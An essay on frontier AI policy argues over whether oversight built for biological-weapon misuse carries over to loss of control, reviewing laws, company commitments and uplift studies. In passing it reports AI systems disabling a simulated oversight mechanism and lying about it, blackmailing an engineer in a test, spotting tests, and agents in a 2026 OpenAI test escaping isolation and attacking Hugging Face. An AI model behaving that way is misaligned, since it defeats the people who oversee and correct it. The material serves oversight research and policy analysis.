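# Biological misuse as an entry point for broader oversight of frontier AI

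## Weapons misuse, loss of control and the parts of AI oversight

Oversight of frontier AI means outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Much of it is recent. In 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for these companies, and California passed a law on them, SB 53. Both cover, among other dangers, the risk that someone will use a model to help make a biological weapon and the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. Some advocates of regulation had proposed starting with the biological danger, which politicians found easier to grasp, and later applying the same oversight measures to loss of control. How much of that oversight carries over depends on how similar the two dangers are, and they are quite different in several respects.

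### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer chemistry questions and work through a long task on its own. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers instead use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. EU law treats models above it as posing "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above the EU threshold in mid-2025, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

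A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts, so it knows early whether the rules apply. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and any fixed threshold will become outdated. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definition needs an update.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules, gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, developers struggle to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly. Unexpected capabilities matter even in a model that nobody outside its developer has used.

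### Misuse: a person with a model

Laws usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, under the abbreviation CBRN. Biological misuse means that a person uses an AI model to help create or release a biological weapon. The person supplies the intent and carries out the act, using the model as a tool. What matters about the model is its uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with its help than without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable in Washington where more than 50 experts discussed the problem. Some worried that chatbots would give knowledge and troubleshooting help to people who had lacked them. Others were more concerned about specialised biological design tools, which may let already skilled teams attempt more.

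Someone who wants to misuse a model needs access to it first, so misuse normally follows the model's release or the theft of its weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that define the model). Insiders are the exception, because an employee with the right permissions could use an internal system to cause harm. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request.

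After getting access to a model, an attacker must still obtain materials, make the biological agent and release it, and others have a chance to interfere at each step. The developer can train the model to refuse and can restrict who uses its biological features. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers. Health authorities can detect an outbreak and respond, although BioWatch, the US government's programme for detecting a biological release in a city, has struggled with false alarms from naturally occurring microbes. Participants at the roundtable thought that the defences outside the model were currently the most actionable. These defences help with biosecurity but are less useful for other AI risks. A DNA-screening rule, for example, does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

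### Loss of control: the system acts

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded both getting the coin and going to that spot, and the agent had learned the wrong behaviour.

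Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and it runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for example with internet access or permission to execute code. Misalignment alone is therefore not enough. It is also not strictly necessary, because someone could instruct a system to escape control, in which case misuse and loss of control are the same event.

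Experts differ on how severe an incident must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they wrote in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of that. Five months later, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses a graded scale that runs from mere deviations through "bounded" loss of control to the strict kind. It classes the 2026 incidents as bounded, meaning that they did serious damage but people could still contain them. The graded scale is more useful to a regulator, who would want to hear about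 bounded cases long before a strict one.

All of those incidents began inside the developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would run first within the companies that built them, and this is now ordinary practice. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Systems used internally often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than those available to customers. They may be able to change the company's own code or start new training runs, so harm can begin before any release.

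That is a problem for rules with a release trigger, which impose duties only once a developer offers a model to users or places it on the market. Kwon and Casper trace such triggers to product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside use. Other dangerous industries face scrutiny earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

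Preventing loss of control falls mainly to the developer, which trains the system, monitors it and can shut it down. Outsiders can secure their own computers, but there is no independent business that the danger must pass through, as there is with DNA suppliers in biological misuse. Outsiders also know little about a model used only inside the company, because they see only what the company chooses to disclose, without the user complaints, press coverage and academic studies that follow a release.

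### Five parts of oversight

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divides oversight into three stages: auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating after an incident. Dividing oversight by tool makes it easier to see what can be reused from one risk to another. The five tools are evaluation, reporting, access for outside testers, limits on users' access, and power to intervene. Together with the expert staff who operate them, they make up the oversight infrastructure.

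Evaluation means testing the model. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try. For biology, testers might compare how far two groups of novices get with a laboratory task, one with a model and one without. Loss of control also calls for propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about this when the researchers confronted them.

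Reporting duties exist so that governments receive developers' test results. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the risk that the model helps someone build biological weapons. A second duty, which matters more for loss of control, requires the developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

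Access allows outside testers to check models independently of the developer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) draws on two years of government-led testing of leading models, covering biology and chemistry assistance as well as autonomous behaviour, so one institution can evidently have expertise in both. Investigating a loss of control takes deeper access than testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, where a tester can learn a good deal just by questioning the finished model. After the July incident, OpenAI invited in three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its partner Redwood Research. They spent six days on the premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thinks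 a thorough inquiry would need still more access, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

Limits on users' access suit biology best. A developer might offer detailed help with dangerous pathogens only to laboratories it has vetted, and the Federation of American Scientists includes such tiered access among its policy options. A list of approved users does little against loss of control, because the danger does not come from the user. The nearest equivalent is to restrict whether the system can reach the internet, obtain new computing power or copy its own weights. Such limits can fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its July test from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated.

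Power to intervene is legal authority to make a company stop. In a biological case, an official would most naturally use it to hold back a release until the developer had dealt with a dangerous capability. In a loss-of-control case, the official might have to quickly halt something already running inside the company. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a run's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also worry about the number of alerts. If an incident set off 5,000 and staff could review only 50 a week, the backlog would last about two years. Two American bills that have not become law, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI.

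### What makes a risk politically legible

A risk is politically legible when politicians can readily see what the danger is and what they might do about it. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 essay by the computer scientist Wei Dai, similarly uses "legible" for problems that company leaders and policymakers find obvious or at least understandable. A risk is more legible if the harm is of a known kind, if a culprit can be identified, if agencies and laws already exist, and if a test gives a result a layperson can read.

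Biological weapons do well on most of this. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and injured 17, and that the primary suspect was Bruce Ivins, a US Army biological-weapons researcher. A legislator can picture a similar attack with a chatbot, rather than someone like Ivins, supplying the expertise. The attack also had an intentional cause. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the causes that people assign to public problems into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarizes intentional causes as those that can be attributed to a person or group who knowingly did harm.

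Governments could also build on existing law, including the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and newer American rules on buying synthetic DNA. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, warned that AI could help malicious actors synthesise pathogens. Testing for uplift is the weak spot, as the roundtable's participants found clean estimates hard to produce, partly because laboratory work depends on skills that people acquire only by practice.

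For a long time, loss of control was the opposite case. Bengio and colleagues call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". Blame is hard to assign when a company's system does something the company never wanted. In Stone's terms, the cause looks more inadvertent than intentional. Loss of control also has no counterpart to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. A model may pass a safety test because it is safe or because it detected the test.

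Legibility can change quickly, however. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* says that policymakers often respond to AI risk after a single release or demonstration surprises them. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to exploit software weaknesses pushed cyber risk to the top of the American AI agenda. The attack on Hugging Face likewise made loss of control more legible, since it had a named victim and a company to hold responsible, and it did not involve biology. Legibility also does not guarantee action. Several people who commented on Dai's essay doubted that leaders hold back a model just because they understand what is wrong with it. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok had adopted that name.

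A law that covers loss of control is weak evidence that starting with biological misuse led oversight to expand that far. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control alongside help with weapons, but its drafters may have wanted both from the outset. Later rules may owe more to the events of 2026 than to the work of biosecurity specialists.

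## The argument for starting with biological misuse

People who want governments to start with biology are making a claim about danger and a claim about politics. The political claim is the more contestable. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Biological misuse is concrete, governments can test for it, and it worries both parties.
2. It can therefore win support for oversight institutions that loss of control could not win by itself.
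3. Those institutions are general enough to serve for loss of control too.
4. Governments will extend them to loss of control in time, meaning before the danger becomes serious.

The argument needs all four. A country could run an excellent biological testing programme for years and never apply it to anything else.

### Who has made the argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come closest to stating the whole argument in public. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee that July, sorts AI's risks by when they would arrive. Problems such as bias and misinformation were already present. Large-scale misuse, especially in biology, might be two to three years away, and trouble controlling autonomous systems would come later. Amodei thought the long-term risks were hard for policymakers to approach because they were so abstract and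 distant. He suggested that it might be best to address them indirectly, by dealing with nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". He recommended that new models pass safety tests, with national security misuse as the top priority, and added that similar tests could measure whether an autonomous system was able to escape control.

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) applied the idea to a testing regime. The company singled out national security as an area where outside testing already looked useful and governments had natural strengths, citing models that speed up the creation of bioweapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. It argued that testing current systems would also provide "infrastructure we can use for the systems of the future". But Anthropic also warned about loss of control, where models act against human intentions.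 It conceded that such behaviour is inherently hard to measure, and recommended starting straight away on tools to measure it, as insurance.

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supplied the most detailed template. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains a kind of rule he had helped METR develop the year before. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or even further development until those safeguards are ready. His worked example is a model that could guide someone without deep expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon, with, say, a better than 10 percent chance of success. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and could store it only where terrorists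 would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

Such a rule is politically attractive because people can accept it without agreeing about the danger. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing.

Karnofsky used weapons to illustrate the rule, however, and did not argue that governments should legislate on biology first. The if-then method does not depend on biology. In his earlier *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, the trigger is a model that could spread on its own, make thousands of copies of itself with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal, and withstand an attempt by a few companies to shut it down.

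All three statements come from a small group of connected people. Amodei runs Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he later joined Anthropic. Rules modelled on tests the company already ran would probably cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from scratch. These interests are a reason to check the premises independently, though not evidence against them.

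Other people are credited with the argument on weaker evidence. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told a forum in May 2024 that new tests were needed for national security and that existing law could mostly handle the rest. One online critic took this to mean that he either cared little about misalignment or was not being frank about it. Clark did not describe the tests as a first step towards something broader. Clark (2025) was more direct, telling a House committee about troubling behaviour that tests had brought out in models from every major lab. He asked for federal capacity to test for national security risks and for risks "further afield". Biosecurity specialists such as those at SecureBio want oversight of biological risk because they are worried about that risk itself.

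### What biology won

Biological misuse was easier to make concrete than other AI risks. In 2023 the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande took test tubes to a White House briefing on how a chatbot could help someone plan a biological attack, and according to TIME they made a strong impression on security officials. Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed when Amodei testified that July, and that they focused on the possibility of a biological attack.

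Warnings about loss of control were harder to act on, and Clark (2025) explained why in *Import AI 410*. He imagined a senior official who starts the day with a war in Europe, a possible rise in prices and classified reports of planned attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then says that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. The official's experts disagree about whether the technology is even important. Every response has a drawback, since export controls anger an industry, a new institute takes staff from other work, and legislation uses up political favours. If everything succeeds, the official has prevented a disaster that most people had never heard of.

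The contrast was already weakening when Clark wrote. Two months later, at the House hearing where he testified, the Florida Republican Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", models that act normally for months before something activates them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes the hearing as the most serious discussion of very powerful AI that Congress had ever held. A blackmail experiment is about as easy to picture as a test tube, so biology's advantage as an entry point was probably smaller by mid-2025 than in 2023.

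Alarm about biology did not quickly produce institutions either. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalled that it had been hard to interest most policymakers and companies in anything beyond laissez-faire. Anthropic had settled for supporting transparency laws, which he thought were insufficient but all that was possible. Both he and SecureBio say the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos changed the politics. He expected biological risks to follow soon and risks from autonomous AI not long afterwards. If he is right, the political change came from cyber risk rather than from biological risk, which his testimony had used to argue for oversight.

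Some of the policy action prompted by concern about biological misuse was biodefence. As evidence that policymakers have taken note, TIME cites defensive measures in America's AI Action Plan and the priority that Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review gave to chemical and biological defence. Such measures may save many lives, but officials learn nothing from them about what is happening inside an AI company.

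Concern about biological misuse probably did more for oversight through companies' own policies. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that Anthropic's commitments on biological and chemical weapons had pushed a busy company to build defences against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules). He also said that most AI regulation, passed or likely to pass, borrowed heavily from company policies like these.

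### Reuse and timing

Some oversight measures serve several purposes. Karnofsky pointed out that many threats call for similar safeguards, such as strong security for model weights. His playbook also describes how a government might take over a whole system of oversight. A few companies adopt a voluntary standard, which creates work for auditors and test designers. When the government later decides to regulate, it hires those people and copies their methods.

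Karnofsky tried to extend the weapons template himself in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A tripwire is a capability that triggers a requirement for safeguards. Two of his six proposed tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns a model that could do the work of a leading AI company's research teams. For the weapons tripwires, he could describe a demanding final test, in which a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He could also name the safeguards, which are to prevent users from getting the model's help with weapons and to prevent thieves from taking its weights.

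He also had ideas for testing AI research ability, but the safeguards were less certain. One safeguard was a plan for avoiding and detecting "rogue" behaviour, ideally with wide support among alignment researchers. He wrote that the science was young and that it was unclear how or when anyone could do this reliably. A regulator could easily copy the form of the weapons rule, but it would be requiring a safeguard that nobody knew how to provide.

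A safeguard can be open to attack if its official justification is a weak argument about biological misuse, even when other risks provide a better reason to keep it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some companies' promises on weight security had put too much emphasis on the lone bioterrorist. Anyone able to steal a model, retrain it and run it would have considerable resources, and probably an easier way to get a weapon. Weight security still matters a great deal for a model that can automate AI research, because a state that stole one might quickly catch up with the leaders.

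The assumption about timing has held up poorly. In 2023, Amodei placed biological misuse before loss of control, which would have left time to practise on the first before facing the second. Karnofsky's illustrative timeline, published in September 2024, began with one or two years of voluntary commitments, followed by formal standards and audits. Regulation might be possible after about two years at the earliest, around September 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. People could still contain the damage, so there was still some chance to prepare. But a government that had followed the timeline exactly would have faced a serious loss-of-control incident before it had any binding rules.

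### Objections and replies

Customers cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so a rule about misuse tends to apply only once a model is released and to miss harm that begins inside the developer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives the example of an AI agent that sabotages research within the company. It adds that halting training does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, along with better forecasts, monitoring inside the company and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

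Anthropic's proposals show how easily oversight can become tied to a model's release. *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP*, its March 2025 advice on the American AI Action Plan, put national security testing first. According to a reader's summary, it recommended that the government require tests before deployment once models reached ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's own policy that calls for stronger protection against weapons misuse. The company's 2026 legislative proposal includes loss of control among the risks that testers must examine, but the government's main power is still to block or reverse deployment. Adding loss of control does not by itself make the duties begin earlier.

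Rules aimed at biological misuse don't have to take effect only at release, however. Amodei's 2023 testimony asked for tests at regular checkpoints during training, and Karnofsky's weapons commitment covered storing a model as well as releasing it. IAPS's *Catching bugs* draws lessons for AI from the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires people who work with certain dangerous agents to register with a federal agency and accept inspections, starting at the research stage. The programme has suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s. An AI law modelled on the rules for pathogens, instead of those for consumer products, would cover internal use from the outset. The real difficulty is that legislators who mainly want to stop customers from misusing AI have less reason to pay for earlier checks.

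A narrow mandate may also become hard to widen. After the June 2025 hearing, a written answer published by the U.S. House (2025) recommended that Congress permanently authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate "national security relevant capabilities". It is unclear whether that wording covers a model's tendency to deceive its testers, which is a propensity rather than a capability. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 draft guidance, to which METR responded, similarly focused on managing misuse risk. An agency with a mandate like this would probably hire weapons specialists and judge its success by their work.

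In 2024, Anthropic wanted a "minimal viable policy" partly because regulations are hard to remove once passed, but a narrow law that is hard to remove may also be hard to widen. Amodei's 2026 essay defends a modest start by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep early duties light but a poor reason to leave loss of control out of an agency's remit, a mistake Clark avoided by requesting testing beyond national security.

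Starting with biology also makes the case for broader oversight depend on the biological evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. The literature suggested that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The evidence has changed since then, but an agency created on biological grounds alone would have struggled to answer a legislator who had read that review. Forecasts with dates are another hazard. Amodei warned in 2023 that there could be a substantial risk within two to three years, and three years later he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" cyber ones.

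If-then commitments answer part of this objection, because they apply only if the capability appears. Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 were not close to his weapons tripwire. He also described experiments in which a human expert plays a future AI and advises novices, and noted that these could show whether the basic account of the danger was right. A testing programme deserves some trust if its results can show that its premise is wrong. Such a result would still be awkward for an agency whose mandate covers no other risk.

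People who worry mainly about misalignment also complain that misuse draws attention away from it. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* called misuse through a developer's public interface a "tiny fraction" of the risk from powerful AI, and a strange example to focus on. The reply defended using concrete examples that already exist, and said the question of whether to rely on preventing bad behaviour or detecting it applied more broadly. Some biosecurity specialists worry about neglect of their own field, and CSET's *AI and Biorisk* cautions that focusing only on AI may draw attention away from gaps in ordinary biosecurity.

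It is hard to say how much attention biology takes from alignment, but Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests that a specific commitment can shift money and staff within a company. After Anthropic adopted its safety policy, its security team said it could not comply without more people, and got them. A similar commitment on misalignment might have the same effect if someone could define precisely what would satisfy it.

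### The cost of waiting

Waiting for experts and politicians to agree about loss of control would have had its own drawbacks. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, and so must begin before it exists. Karnofsky similarly argued that companies should not wait for consensus before committing to safeguards, since they do not wait for it before building larger systems. Anthropic warned in 2024 that a major incident could provoke hurried regulation that was both stifling and ineffective.

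The release of Mythos showed how little was in place two years later. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

These are good reasons to start early but weaker reasons to start with biology, because governments could also name several risks together. An American executive order of late 2023, which Karnofsky quotes, did this by describing AI that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Its drafters included loss of control before there was agreement about that risk.

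### Three explanations for a law that covers both risks

A law that covers both biological misuse and loss of control could have come about in at least three ways, but only one fully fits the argument. In that case, lawmakers first regulate biological misuse and later extend the same framework to loss of control. The early drafts would mention weapons but not loss of control. A later draft or amendment would add it, and the people responsible would say that experience with biological testing had made this possible. Ideally, the same offices and test teams would then take on the new work. The order of the drafts would not be enough evidence by itself, since lawmakers might have added loss of control for an unrelated reason.

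Under joint inclusion, both risks appear in the first text. This could easily happen if legislators borrowed from the executive order or from company policies. OpenAI's framework in 2024 tracked four categories of risk, including CBRN, and company policies between them also covered cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action. Biology might still have helped such a law to pass by giving hesitant members a reason to vote for it. The evidence would be in speeches, negotiations and votes, for instance if sponsors opened their case with biology or opponents changed sides because of it. Biology would then have helped win votes for a broad law, which is a smaller role than it has in the argument.

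The text of a rule also may not show which work came first. Anthropic's early safety policy covered accidents as well as misuse, but named bioweapons as its first area of effort. A law might similarly introduce duties for both risks on the same day, even though only the biological tests were ready. We would see the head start by checking when working tests appeared and when agencies hired their specialists.

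The remaining explanation is a separate cause, such as an incident or a surprising new capability. If so, lawmakers would cite the event, the text would change soon after it, and governments with no special rules on AI and biology would react in much the same way. Amodei's account of Mythos follows this pattern, with cyber capability as the cause. Earlier work on biology would still deserve some of the credit if an agency responded to the event using legal powers, reporting channels and trained staff it already had because of biological risk. Showing this would require evidence that the agency actually used them and that the response would have been slower or weaker without them.

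## How well biological risk could be tested

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to test directly whether an AI model makes one more likely. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), reports that the Global Terrorism Database lists 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Testers therefore have to measure something that comes earlier, such as what a model knows or how well people work with its help. The methods, roughly from least to most realistic, are exam questions, probing by experts, comparisons of people with and without a model, and trials in a real laboratory. The more realistic methods are also slower and more expensive.

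### Exam questions and expert probing

The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from 2025, is the best-known exam. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Because 172 of the questions require images, a developer that runs only the text questions covers well under half of the test. The human scores used for comparison come from experts who each answered a subset matched to their specialty, so a model reported to beat the experts may not have answered the same questions they did.

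*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of this general kind. That generation included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An exam costs little to run, and testers can give the same one to every new model, which makes it good for tracking progress. A low score is fairly reassuring, but a high score is harder to interpret because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice might not know what to ask, or might not notice when the answer is wrong.

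In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question a model at length, following up on its answers. They can discover abilities that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the result depends on the specialists' judgement, and an alarming answer may be something anyone could find in a library. Mouton and colleagues added a comparison group so that they would not just be collecting alarming answers.

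### Two studies from January 2024

RAND's study used 15 teams of three researchers. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Every team could use the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

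The main comparison covered 12 of the teams. Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. Two additional teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last. A team skilled at getting round models' safeguards came first, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mostly to diligent reading of published research. Only four teams worked without a model, and one of those, which spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, seems to have underperformed. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured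 its refusals rather than its knowledge.

RAND's press release said that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the results, because the teams had only made plans. The report itself was more cautious, noting that the researchers had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

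OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024) tested GPT-4 with a larger sample of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had the model as well as the internet. The biologists with the model used a research version that would answer dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Rocco Casagrande, who had taken the test tubes to the White House, co-wrote the paper.

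With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, any of which could have appeared significant by chance, so it applied a stricter threshold than usual. If it had looked only at total accuracy, it would have reported a significant difference.

OpenAI also doubted that statistical significance was the right test, because the usual standards guard against false alarms, and in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. It did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. It tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and found that more people reached it with the model on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

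Both studies tested only written work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find online, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to hold an attacker back. If so, a better written answer might not bring anyone much closer to a weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noted the reliance on written tasks when it announced further research with OpenAI.

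### A trial in the laboratory

The largest published test of practical work ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after they came out during the trial.

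The researchers had declared in advance that their main measure would be completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but the work proved much harder. At the success rate they saw, the study would have had only about a 36 percent chance of producing a significant result if a model doubled people's odds of finishing. The confidence interval ran from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

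Other results favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that help from AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they concluded that the average benefit was probably modest.

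Participants' opinions help explain the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that exams may overstate how useful a model is to novices, or that these novices may not have learned to get the most out of the models, but they could not tell the two explanations apart from the trial's results.

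Even this trial did not fully reproduce a real attack, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested only novices, whereas some biosecurity experts worry more about skilled teams. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by April Anthropic was testing a much stronger model. A regulator who required this kind of evidence before each release would always be judging an old model.

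### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had to decide whether to apply its stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them if a model had reached a certain capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which reported the model's testing, covered every method on the ladder short of a full laboratory trial. The tests included comparisons of people with and without the model, expert red-teaming, virology questions and a test of evading DNA screening. Anthropic still could not rule out the level of uplift that called for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the specific worry was a novice terrorist. He said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the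 model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the safeguards that followed. Classifiers check what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of material about CBRN weapons. They are meant to stop long, detailed assistance rather than single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. This limit might also slow a model trying to copy its own weights elsewhere. The classifiers would not help with that, since they look only for content about weapons.

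Hong and colleagues later included Opus 4 without its classifiers in their trial, but the results do not settle whether Anthropic was right. The average novice seems to have gained little, although the trial could not rule out a benefit of about 2.6 times, and nobody had said how large a benefit would be too much.

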